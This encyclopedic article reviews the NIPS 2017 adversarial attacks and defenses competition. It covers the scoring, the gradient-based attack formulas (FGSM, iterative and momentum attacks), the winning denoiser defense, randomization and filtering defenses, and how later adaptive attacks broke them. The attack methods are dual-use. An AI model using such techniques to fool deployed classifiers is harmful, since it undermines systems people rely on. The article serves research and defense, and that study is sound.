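# The defense track of the NIPS 2017 adversarial attacks and defenses competition

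## The task, the rules and the scoring

Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran the NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defenses from July to October 2017. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get them wrong. Teams submitted programs that produce adversarial images, image classifiers meant to withstand them, or both, and the organizers ran every classifier against every attack. NIPS, now NeurIPS, is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the main machine-learning conferences. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), the conference picked this contest and four others from 23 proposals for its first competition track. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing won the defense side with a neural network that cleans images before they reach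 the classifier.

### How attackers make adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in the color values of an image and returns a score for each possible class. An attacker tries to change the top-scoring class while changing the image very little. The contest set a perturbation limit, ε, which is the most that any color value of any pixel may change on a scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 16, a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all of them at once.

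The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does exactly that. Let $x$ be the image as a list of numbers, $y$ its correct label and $J(x, y)$ the classifier's loss, which grows as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss rises as each color value rises. FGSM moves every value once, by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss:

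$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The sign function appears because the limit applies to each component of $\delta$ separately. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by about $\nabla_x J \cdot \delta$. Each component can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, so the attacker gets the largest rise by setting each one to ε times the sign of the matching gradient component. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the Inception classifiers that many entrants used, has 268,203 color values, so changes that each have a negligible effect on the loss can together change the label.

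FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation over the whole distance ε, and the true loss may curve. The iterative version takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each and clips the result so that it stays within ε of the original:

$$x_0^{adv} = x, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\big)\Big\}$$

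Both formulas describe a non-targeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label, uses it in the loss, and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Projected gradient descent is a common name for iterative gradient attacks that stay within ε, and a widely used version starts from a random point inside that limit.

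### What the attacker knows

Anyone who uses these formulas directly on a defended model needs its gradient. This is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the whole defended model, including its weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organizers' report on the contest, distinguishes two weaker positions. In one, the attacker can't look inside the model but can send it inputs and observe the answers. In the other, the attacker can do neither and has to produce images that would fool most classifiers. The contest put its attackers in this last position, called a black-box attack without queries.

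Such attacks can work because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured transfer on ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs for this research, using a one-step attack closely related to FGSM with a limit of about 16. The classifier Inception v3 mislabeled 69.6 percent of the images when the attack was computed on Inception v3 itself, and 43.8 percent when it was computed on a different network, Inception v4. Part of each number is ordinary error, since Inception v3 has an accuracy of 76.7 percent on unaltered photographs, according to the winning team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017).

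Iterative attacks are more effective than one-step attacks against the model they target, but they transfer less well to other models because many steps tend to overfit the perturbation to that model. Attackers usually address this by computing the attack on several models at once, because an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool a model the attacker has never examined.

In an oblivious attack, an intermediate case that matters a good deal for this contest, the attacker knows the classifier but not the defense in front of it, and so computes the attack on the undefended classifier. Published results do not always use this term. Liao and colleagues label some of their test attacks "white-box" but acknowledge in a footnote that they are oblivious by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's definition. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues,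 2017), by the team that came second, uses the term "vanilla attack" when the attacker does not know that the defense randomly resizes and pads each image.

The standard defense at the time was adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data. Tramèr and colleagues found a flaw in the version that takes little compute, which uses one-step attacks on the model being trained. Training can end with a loss surface so sharply curved around each image that the gradient no longer leads to a strong attack, although strong attacks still exist. In their tests, one-step attacks computed on a different model then worked better than those computed on the trained model itself. An adversarially trained Inception v3 erred on 26.6 percent of images when the attack was computed on it, and on 36.3 percent when the attack was computed on Inception v4.

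Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, also trains the model on adversarial examples made for several other models, whose gradients the training cannot distort. They prove a bound on the trained model's error under future black-box attacks, provided that the model withstands the attacks used in training and that the future attacks are not much stronger on average.

### Why a contest

Most machine learning results are easy to check by counting errors on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Kurakin and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for defenses, which have to withstand inputs that an opponent will choose later and that no fixed test set can represent. A researcher who proposes a defense and also selects the attacks on it may select weak ones, or may fail to anticipate an attack that works in a new way. New attacks are also hard to evaluate, because an attack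 may succeed only because its inventor implemented the benchmark defense badly. In a contest, different people build the attacks and the defenses, and both sides want to win.

The organizers, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, wrote that a defense would ideally come with a theoretical proof, but that deep networks are hard to analyze theoretically. They offered the contest as an intermediate form of evaluation, "not as conclusive as a theoretical proof", but they thought it simulated real security much better than a test by the defense's own inventors.

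That argument depends on attackers who try hard. The contest had no prize money, according to the NeurIPS competition page, although two other contests in the track offered $10,000. The reward was an invitation to present at the conference, which seems to have been enough for some entrants. Akiba recounts in *NIPS'17 Adversarial Learning Competition* that his team, which placed fourth among the non-targeted attacks, spent almost all its working hours on the contest toward the end and trained its attack on 128 graphics processors.

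### Tracks, timetable and images

The competition had one track for non-targeted attacks, one for targeted attacks and one for defenses. Teams in every track submitted programs. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, provided the competition pages, the leaderboard and the upload system, while the organizers ran all submissions on their own infrastructure.

Google Brain announced the contest in May 2017 and opened it in early July. Teams could see how their programs performed in three optional development rounds, which closed on August 1, September 1 and September 15. Final submissions were due on October 1, and only the final round counted toward the ranking.

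The organizers wanted a familiar task, so that teams could reuse existing classifiers and focus on the adversarial part. They also wanted images that nobody could have trained on, so they collected new photographs compatible with the ImageNet classes, labeled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Teams received 1,000 of these images for development, and another 5,000 stayed secret until the final evaluation. This labeling method probably favors photographs that existing classifiers already get right, so accuracies from the contest are not comparable with accuracies on ImageNet's own test images. The winning defense scored about 95 percent on attacked contest images, well above the 76.7 percent that Liao and colleagues report for Inception v3 on unaltered ImageNet photographs.

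Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. If it ran over, the organizers' system interrupted it and moved on to the next batch. This limited attackers because every additional step or model in an iterative attack takes time. The participant toshi-k, in *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, reports stopping a non-targeted attack on three models at 15 steps, and a targeted one at 14, to finish in time, and says both would be easy to strengthen with more computation. The contest therefore tested defenses against attacks limited to an average of five seconds per image.

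### The final evaluation

The organizers split the 5,000 secret images into 50 batches of 100. They assigned each batch one value of ε, drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, which applied to every attack on that batch. Each attack program received the images and the value of ε, and targeted attacks also received a target label for each image. The programs then produced altered versions of the images. The organizers' software clipped every altered image to within ε of the original, so no attack could gain by exceeding the limit. Finally, each defense program ran on the images from each attack and returned one label per image.

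Akiba and his teammates believed that ε could be any of the 13 whole numbers from 4 to 16 and trained their attack network to produce 13 separate outputs. According to the organizers, the final round used only four of those values.

A defense earned one point for each correct label and none for a wrong or missing one. Write $A$ for the set of attacks that counted, $N$ for the number of images, $I_k$ for the $k$-th image and $y_k$ for its true label. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The average score of a defense $d$ is then

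$$\text{average score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) = y_k\,\big]$$

A non-targeted attack earned a point whenever a defense returned a wrong label, while a targeted attack earned one only when the defense returned the target label.

The set $A$ included both non-targeted and targeted attacks but left out any that crashed or ran out of time on some images. Teams submitted 156 attacks, 91 non-targeted and 65 targeted, but apparently only 145 counted. Dividing the winner's points by its normalized score gives a maximum of 725,000 points, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images each.

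This average alone decided the ranking. Because all 145 attacks had equal weight, a defense that failed on every image from one attack and on none from the others would still score 99.3 percent. Weak attacks counted as much as strong ones, and about two fifths of the submitted attacks were targeted, which Kurakin and colleagues call much weaker than non-targeted attacks. A team that wanted to win therefore had little reason to worry about the single attack most dangerous to it, as long as it did well against most of the others.

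After the competition the organizers also computed a worst-case score, the accuracy of each defense against whichever attack hurt it most:

$$\text{worst-case score}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\min_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) = y_k\,\big]$$

Even this number somewhat overstates the defense's robustness. It is based on the same attack for all 5,000 images, but an opponent with all the attack programs could use a different one on each image. It also pools the four values of ε, so higher accuracy at ε = 4 can partly offset very low accuracy at ε = 16.

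### What rivals could see

In the final round, an attack program could not inspect or query a rival's defense. The organizers ran each submission in an isolated container with no outside access and generated the adversarial images without feedback from the defenses. Attackers also lacked the true labels that the formulas call for. Sangxia Huang, who took second place in both attack tracks, instead used the label his own classifier assigned to each image.

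These restrictions helped the defenders. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), a report co-written by Kurakin on the 2018 successor contest, notes that the 2017 attacks had to be generic. It says that defending against generic attacks is much simpler than defending against attacks made for a particular model. In the 2018 contest, attackers could query the defended model up to 1,000 times per image.

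The teams were not completely separated, however. Some results circulated during the contest, since Akiba recalls that other participants had already noticed the unusual running time of his team's attack. One participant also shared working baseline programs for attacks and defenses in the forum thread *PyTorch starters for NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defense*.

Tramèr and colleagues made the most consequential disclosure when they publicly released their classifier, an Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training, after it won the first development round. Anyone could then compute white-box attacks on it, and many attackers did, including toshi-k and the winning team from Tsinghua. Tramèr and colleagues note that most of the top defenses in the final round still built on the released model. Attackers therefore had the weights of the model underlying these defenses, but didn't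 know what each team had added in front of it, such as an image-cleaning network or a random resizing step.

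## The winning defense and its authors' own experiments

The Tsinghua team, which competed as TSAIL, consisted of Fangzhou Liao, Ming Liang, Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang, Xiaolin Hu and Jun Zhu. Adversarial training requires a single network to learn both to classify photographs and to resist adversarial noise. Liao and colleagues argued that doing both is harder than doing either alone and that one network may not need to do both. As an alternative, they left an existing classifier unchanged and trained a separate network, a denoiser, to clean its input.

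### Cleaning the pixels

The simplest version is a pixel-guided denoiser, which learns to reproduce the original photograph. If $x$ is the original, $x^*$ the adversarial version and $\hat{x}$ the denoiser's output, the training loss adds up the absolute differences between color values:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_1$$

The team tried two network designs. One, a denoising autoencoder, compresses the image into a small internal representation and rebuilds it from there, which loses fine detail. With an autoencoder in front of it, Inception v3 correctly classified 58.3 percent of unaltered photographs, compared with 76.7 percent on its own.

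The other design, a U-net, came from medical image segmentation. It has a downward path of five blocks of convolutional layers, four of which halve the resolution, and an upward path of four blocks that restore it. Lateral connections carry the feature maps at each resolution straight across to the upward path, so fine detail does not have to pass through the narrow middle. The U-net also doesn't redraw the picture. It outputs an estimate $d\hat{x}$ of the adversarial noise and subtracts that from the input:

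$$\hat{x} = x^* - d\hat{x}$$

Predicting the noise is easier than rebuilding a whole image, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only to 75.3 percent.

The U-net removed much of the pixel error but did not improve accuracy. On the test images that the authors call "white-box", at ε = 16, it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, while the autoencoder cut it only to 0.0360. Yet Inception v3 correctly labeled just 13.8 percent of the images cleaned by the U-net, slightly fewer than the 14.4 percent with no defense, and 36.7 percent of those cleaned by the autoencoder. The mismatch was larger for FGSM alone. In results that Liao and colleagues give in their supplement, the U-net removed about three quarters of the pixel error, but accuracy fell from 23.9 to 21.8 percent.

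### The error amplification effect

To find the cause, the team compared Inception v3's internal responses to an original photograph and to an altered version of it. Let $f_l(x)$ be the response at layer $l$. For an altered image $x_p$, the relative difference at that layer is

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)|}{|f_l(x)|}$$

Liao and colleagues computed this difference for 30 images from a four-step iterative attack on three models at ε = 16, for which pixel error was a poor guide to accuracy. For images cleaned by the pixel-guided denoiser, the difference was small at first but grew through the network, nearly matching that of the uncleaned adversarial images at the top layer. They called this growth the error amplification effect. For images with Gaussian noise, the final difference was much smaller. This contrast suggests that the pattern of the leftover noise matters more than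 its amount. An attacker picks a pattern that strongly affects the classifier, and a fainter copy of it can still have a large effect.

Thirty images from one attack on one network are weak evidence, but *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) reports similar growth in a different network, VGG-16, on small images. The paper studies networks that store their internal values with fewer bits. It also explains how the growth can arise. If layer $i$ enlarges the difference between two inputs by at most a factor $k_i$, the whole network enlarges it by at most the product of all the $k_i$, which can grow exponentially with depth when the factors exceed 1. This product is only an upper limit, and most perturbations may stay far below it.

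Liao and colleagues describe the noise as "progressively amplified", which may be misleading because the noise seems to grow in a few sharp jumps rather than steadily. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured the growth ratio between consecutive layers for 12 combinations of network and dataset. On average, the largest ratio made up about 70 percent of the sum of all ratios. This share is a crude measure, since the ratios multiply along the network.

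### Training on the classifier's responses

Since the damage showed up in the upper layers, the team moved the training target there. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) keeps the U-net and changes only the loss:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

In each training step, the denoiser cleans an adversarial image, and the classifier then processes both the cleaned image and the original photograph. The loss is the difference between the classifier's two responses at the chosen layer. The gradient of this loss passes back through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and updates only the denoiser. Pixel errors add to the loss only if they change the response at the chosen layer, so even a tiny remnant of the adversarial perturbation adds a lot if the classifier amplifies it.

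The authors built three variants of the denoiser, each with a different training loss. The feature-guided denoiser's loss compares the outputs of the classifier's last convolutional layer for the cleaned image and the original photograph. These outputs contain more detail than the logits. The logit-guided denoiser's loss compares the logits, which directly determine the classifier's answer. Neither variant needs correct labels, because the original photograph supplies the target. The class-label-guided denoiser does need them, because its loss is the classifier's ordinary loss on the cleaned image.

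### The main experiment

For training, Liao and colleagues took 30,000 photographs from ImageNet's training set, 30 per class, and attacked each one in seven ways, which gave 210,000 adversarial images. Four of the attacks were FGSM, computed on Inception v3, on Inception ResNet v2, on a ResNet, and on all three together. The rest were iterative attacks of two, four and eight steps on the three models together. They drew ε at random from the integers 1 to 16. They trained the defense to protect Inception v3, using 20 to 30 passes through the data on six GPUs.

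The team tested on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The "white-box" images came from FGSM on Inception v3 and the four-step iterative attack on the three models, both of which had also supplied training images. For the black-box images, the team ran FGSM and a four-step iterative attack on Inception v4, which none of the training attacks had used. They compared HGD with a version of Inception v3 trained with ensemble adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

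| Defense | Unaltered | "White-box", ε = 4 | "White-box", ε = 16 | Black-box, ε = 4 | Black-box, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| Logit-guided HGD | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

Logit-guided HGD lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by half a percentage point and scored higher than the other three on all the attacked ones. In the layer-by-layer measurement, its cleaned images ended close to the level measured for random noise. The feature-guided variant scored at most two points lower than the logit-guided one in each column.

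The class-label-guided variant reached 73.2 percent on "white-box" images at ε = 16, the best result, but only 74.9 percent on unaltered photographs. It scored 75.8 percent on attacked photographs at ε = 4, higher than on the unaltered ones. This may be due to label leaking, in which a denoiser trained with true labels learns to recover the label that FGSM used from the pattern of the noise.

Each attacked column averages two attacks. According to the supplement, HGD scored 74.2 percent on the "white-box" FGSM images at ε = 16 and 64.1 percent on the iterative ones. Liao and colleagues also ran a harder black-box test, with attacks on five models at once. At ε = 16, HGD scored 70.5 percent against FGSM, while ensemble adversarial training scored 50.2 percent. Liao and colleagues describe the test as a win for HGD by a large margin, but the two defenses nearly tied against the strongest attack,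 an eight-step iterative one, with 59.4 and 59.3 percent. This attack was also the most similar to those of the leading attack teams, who ran iterative attacks on several models together.

The paper lists shorter training as another advantage. HGD needed 30,000 photographs and fewer than 30 passes, while ensemble adversarial training takes about 200 passes over the full ImageNet training set, according to the paper. The comparison favors HGD because an adversarially trained classifier also has to learn to classify, whereas HGD relied on an Inception v3 that had already done so. Combining the two methods added little. A denoiser trained for the adversarially trained classifier reached 72.1 percent accuracy on black-box images at ε = 16, about the same as HGD with the ordinary Inception v3.

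### Other classifiers, unseen classes and added noise

HGD apparently learned something about adversarial noise that did not depend much on the exact classifier or the objects in the picture. Liao and colleagues put the denoiser guided by Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, and the ResNet's accuracy on black-box images at ε = 16 rose from 48.6 to 72.7 percent, compared with 74.6 percent using a denoiser trained for it. In another experiment, they trained on 750 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested on the remaining 250. The denoiser scored 72.2 percent on black-box images at ε = 16, as in the main experiment, and 65.7 percent on "white-box" ones.

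Pixel by pixel, the images that HGD cleaned were further from the originals than the adversarial images had been, so it had not learned to remove the noise in the ordinary sense. The authors plotted the predicted noise against the true noise and fitted a line. The slope was below 1 for the pixel-guided denoiser, which removed only part of the perturbation, and above 1 for HGD, with a wide scatter. HGD seems to add a counter-pattern that restores the classifier's original responses, whether or not it restores the pixels.

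The low slope suggested subtracting the pixel-guided denoiser's noise estimate twice. Doing so raised accuracy on "white-box" images at ε = 16 from 13.8 to 50.8 percent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 73.7 percent. It closed about two thirds of the gap to HGD at ε = 16, but only a little over a third at ε = 4. Much of the pixel-guided denoiser's failure therefore came from removing too little of the attack's pattern, and a better-scaled pixel denoiser would have been a stronger rival than the one in the main comparison.

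### The competition entry

The program that won the defense track was larger than the default version in the paper. It contained four classifiers, each with its own feature-guided denoiser: an Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2, both with ensemble adversarial training, plus a ResNet-152 and a ResNeXt-101. The program averaged their logits and returned the class with the highest score.

The ensemble tests in the supplement favor a separate denoiser for each classifier, although they used only two classifiers and logit-guided denoisers. On black-box images at ε = 16, the pair scored 56.6 percent undefended, 72.7 percent with one shared denoiser, and 75.7 percent with a denoiser for each classifier. Averaging the two cleaned images and giving the result to both classifiers yielded 74.5 percent.

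The team also made a new training set. Kurakin and colleagues report that it started from 20,000 photographs, with 15,000 for training and 5,000 for validation according to the supplement. The authors list 14 attacks, and 14 versions of 15,000 photographs again make 210,000 images. But one of the 14 "attacks" leaves the photograph unchanged, and another adds random noise. Of the other 12, three are FGSM and nine are iterative attacks on seven or eight models at once. Some of the nine are adaptive, starting with a weak attack and moving to a stronger one only if some model still classifies the image correctly. The training set therefore contained both weak and strong attacks.

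All these attacks used ε = 16, although the final round also included 4, 8 and 12. The choice of models to attack probably mattered more. Several were public, adversarially trained classifiers, including the Inception ResNet v2 that many rivals also attacked, so the training images must have resembled many of the images in the final round. Liao and colleagues say that HGD's ability depends on how representative its training attacks are, and they name a better selection of attacks as future work.

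### Attackers who don't know about the denoiser

The authors made the "white-box" test images using the weights of Inception v3 but not the denoiser, which is why they call these attacks oblivious in a footnote. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defined the term in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of programs that detect adversarial examples. They call this the weakest of their three threat models and say that any defense should trivially withstand it.

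Carlini and Wagner's results show that testing a defense on attacks made without knowledge of it can predict little about how it handles attacks designed against it. One detector for images of handwritten digits caught 98.5 percent of the adversarial examples made without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner computed the attack on the defended model, it succeeded every time, with changes to the images that were only about 10 percent larger on average.

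Liao and colleagues cared more about black-box attacks because they considered white-box attacks less likely in real systems. That priority was sensible for this contest, since its rules kept the defenses hidden. Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that denoising can work against black-box attacks, even though such defenses have failed against attackers who know about them. But the paper's black-box attacks were oblivious too, since they were computed on Inception v4 with no denoiser in front. An attacker who knew the type of defense, but not its weights, could train a similar denoiser, compute the attack through both the denoiser and the classifier, and rely on it transferring to the real defense. Carlini and Wagner test detectors against this kind of attacker, but Liao and colleagues did not test HGD this way.

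*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) quotes the footnote and replies that security against oblivious attacks is "not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. The team had published its code and trained models as TSAIL's *Guided-Denoise*, so Athalye and Carlini could attack the denoiser and classifier together, and they reduced the accuracy to zero. Even so, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still lists HGD as making a classifier more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks.

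## The final results and the other leading defenses

In the final round, 107 defenses faced 91 non-targeted and 65 targeted attacks. The table, with figures from Kurakin and colleagues, shows the top five defenses, the organizers' best baseline and the entry with the highest worst-case score. The last column gives the median time per batch of 100 images.

| Rank | Team | Average score (%) | Worst-case score (%) | Seconds per batch |
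|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3 | 11.8 | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5 | 26.7 | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2 | 29.2 | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | 6.8 | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 | 17 |
| 56 | Baseline (ensemble adversarial training) | 77.3 | 1.9 | 17 |

TSAIL won by three points, while only 1.3 points separated second place from fifth. TSAIL's program was also the fastest of the top five, although it ran four classifiers and four denoisers.

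The baseline in 56th place is the Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues released after winning the first development round. That round had 70 submissions, and the model scored 95.3 percent, compared with 89.9 percent for the runner-up. The model's final score was 18 points below its first-round score, but the release may not explain the whole drop, because attackers had also improved their methods in general.

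### How much one attack counted

Dividing TSAIL's 691,044 points by its normalized score of 0.953164 gives a maximum score of 725,000, and every other defense in the table gives the same maximum. At 5,000 points per attack, that means 145 attacks counted. Xie and colleagues write that their defense faced all 156 submitted attacks, but 11 of those presumably crashed or ran out of time. The same calculation for the attack tracks gives a maximum of 525,000, so apparently only 105 of the 107 defenses counted there.

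The attack that hurt TSAIL most cut its accuracy to 11.8 percent, which means about 4,408 wrong labels out of 5,000. The effect on the average was small:

$$\frac{4{,}408}{725{,}000} \approx 0.006$$

TSAIL lost about 0.6 percentage points to this attack and would have averaged 95.9 percent without it. It would have taken about five more attacks this effective to erase its lead, assuming they did no extra damage to the runner-up.

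Sangxia Huang's non-targeted attack fooled every counted defense on at least 34.1 percent of the images, so none of them, including TSAIL's winning defense, labeled more than 65.9 percent of Huang's images correctly. For toshi-k's attack, the limit was 66.8 percent. TSAIL averaged 95.3 percent across all attacks, so it must have done much better against the many weaker ones.

Equal weighting also affected the attackers' ranking. Akiba's team came fourth among the non-targeted attacks but first in an unofficial ranking, modeled on Google's PageRank, that Kurakin and colleagues mention. They take this as a sign that the attack was especially effective against strong defenses.

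### The attack that won both attack tracks

TSAIL also won both attack tracks, with a method that Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe in detail. An ordinary iterative attack follows only the current gradient at every step. The momentum attack instead follows a running sum $g$ of the gradients so far, each scaled to the same size, which keeps its direction steadier:

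$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep, and the team used μ = 1, so they kept their full weight. In a test at ε = 16, attacks computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 48.8 percent of images with momentum and 22.8 percent without it. The non-targeted entry took ten steps against the combined logits of eight networks, including the classifier that Tramèr and colleagues had released. It fooled the defenses 78.2 percent of the time on average.

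The targeted version produced the chosen label 40.2 percent of the time. The team had seen no transfer of targeted examples between networks, so it attacked several widely used public ones. The success rate suggests that many defenses behaved much like those networks.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) gives the official results of TSAIL's non-targeted attack against individual defenses. The attack fooled the released classifier on 93.0 percent of the images, the second- and third-placed defenses on 43.2 and 43.9 percent, and TSAIL's own defense on 13.6 percent. The 13.6 percent matches the attack's lowest success rate against any defense, so TSAIL's defense withstood it better than any other entry did. The team trained its denoisers on attacks that closely resembled its attack entry, so some of this resistance may not extend to attacks of a different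 design.

### Second place: random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues, who competed as iyswim, put two random operations that need no training in front of the released classifier. The first resizes the image to a randomly chosen size, and the second places the result at a random position on a slightly larger canvas of zeros. They reasoned that an iterative attack overfits its perturbation to one network, so a small change in the image's scale or position may destroy the perturbation's effect.

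The canvas measures 331 by 331 pixels. An image resized to $r$ by $r$ pixels can take $331 - r + 1$ horizontal positions and as many vertical ones, which gives $(332 - r)^2$ padding patterns. For $r = 310$ there are $22^2 = 484$. The contest entry drew $r$ from 310 to 330, for a total of

$$\sum_{r=310}^{330} (332 - r)^2 = 3{,}794$$

patterns. In their other experiments, the team let $r$ start at 299, which gives 12,528.

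For each image, the contest program drew 30 random patterns, flipped the image half the time and averaged the 30 predictions. The average score of the released classifier rose from 77.3 to 92.4 percent, so randomization removed about two thirds of its errors. The median time per batch rose from 17 to 126 seconds.

Before the contest results, the team had tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of its test networks classified correctly. Randomization lowered accuracy on the unaltered photographs by 0.8 percentage points for the released classifier and by 2.7 for Inception v3. How much it helped against oblivious attacks depended heavily on the attack. An iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to zero, and randomization restored it to 96.9 percent. Against FGSM with ε = 10, randomization raised accuracy only from 33.0 to 52.4 percent.

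The iterative attacks in these tests search for a change just large enough to alter the label. The resulting image may lie barely past the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can move it back. Enlarging the images from 330 to 331 pixels in each dimension raised the accuracy of Inception v3 under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 2.6 to 97.8 percent. Randomly changing the brightness instead of the size and position gave only 34.5 percent. Contest attackers were limited only by ε, so they had no reason to keep their perturbations so small, and TSAIL's attack still fooled this defense on 43.2 percent of the images.

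For their strongest attack, Xie and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows about the randomization but can't predict which pattern will come up. They chose 21 fixed patterns: four image sizes, each placed in every corner and in the center of the canvas, and a fifth size that filled it. They searched for perturbations that would fool the network under all 21. Because this took so much computation, they ran the test on only 500 photographs. With Carlini and Wagner's method, the accuracy of the randomized released classifier fell from 98.8 percent under the oblivious attack to 86.1 percent, and that of randomized Inception v3 fell from 96.9 to 62.9 percent. Under FGSM with ε = 10, a randomized ResNet was 21.7 percent accurate.

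Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible, and they took the 21-pattern results as evidence that the defense works even against a very strong attack. But an attacker doesn't need to cover every pattern, because a perturbation that works on average over a random sample of patterns will probably work on most of the others too, as later attacks on this defense confirmed. Huang had already used a version of this idea in the contest, averaging the gradient over a few random distortions of the image. In Huang's own tests at ε = 16, the attack fooled two adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 on 63 and 58 percent of images, without having used either model.

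### Fourth place: median filtering

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, competing as erko, used an even simpler operation, a median filter, which replaces each color value with the median of the values in a 2-by-2-pixel window. This removes isolated extreme values but largely preserves edges. The program then passed the filtered image to several adversarially trained networks and averaged their predictions.

The report by Kurakin and colleagues includes Berdibekov's tests, which used a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with ε = 16 on the contest's development images. The table gives error rates in percent, first without the filter and then with it.

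| Classifier | Attack on seven ordinary networks | Attack on four adversarially trained networks | Attack on nine networks of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four adversarially trained networks, averaged | 28.8 → 35.0 | 100 → 39.4 | 99.4 → 43.1 |
| Inception v3 | 100 → 97.5 | 26.3 → 27.5 | 99.4 → 95.6 |
| Inception v4 | 80.6 → 75.6 | 21.9 → 22.5 | 62.5 → 57.5 |

The filter made a large difference only for the adversarially trained networks, and only against attacks computed on those same networks. It made them slightly worse against attacks computed on ordinary networks. It did almost nothing for the ordinary networks Inception v3 and Inception v4. Berdibekov therefore speculated that the filter does not remove adversarial noise from the image.

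A better explanation for these numbers is that attacks on adversarially trained networks may produce perturbations so specific to those networks that a slight blur makes the perturbations ineffective. The same attacks also transferred poorly, fooling the two ordinary networks on only about a quarter of the images. This explanation would be consistent with the misleading gradients that Tramèr and colleagues found after adversarial training with one-step attacks.

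Berdibekov probably used only 160 images, since all the error rates are multiples of 1/160. The evidence is also limited to oblivious attacks, which Berdibekov computed on the networks without the filter. The filter did even better at smaller perturbation limits. At ε = 2, it reduced the error of the combined adversarially trained networks from 91.9 to 10.6 percent.

Other contestants found a way around filtering during the competition. If neighboring pixels change by similar amounts, the median of a small window changes by about that amount too, so the perturbation survives. Berdibekov reports that the best smoothed attacks could fool defenses that used filtering on 50 to 60 percent of images. toshi-k, who came fifth among the non-targeted attacks, smoothed the gradient across neighboring pixels before each step to help the attack transfer. The smoothing did not reduce the non-targeted attack's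 accuracy, but it sometimes weakened the targeted one.

### Anil Thomas, Stanford & Suns and Rafael Moraes

Kurakin and colleagues describe the first-, second- and fourth-placed defenses but not the third or fifth. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* lists JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming among the image transformations in Anil Thomas's third-placed entry, but does not measure what each contributed. Thomas also came fourth in the targeted attack track.

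Only the results are available here for the fifth-placed team, Stanford & Suns. Its worst-case score of 6.8 percent was the lowest of the top five, although its average was within half a point of third and fourth place. A team listed as "Stanford & Sun", presumably the same people, came third in the non-targeted attack track.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, Rafael Moraes's defense randomly perturbed the image before passing it to their released classifier. They don't specify the type or strength of the noise. The perturbation raised the classifier's average score from 77.3 to 87.2 percent and its worst-case score from 1.9 to 53.6 percent, without increasing the median running time. As with the other defenses built on this classifier, attackers had its weights but could not have seen the added step.

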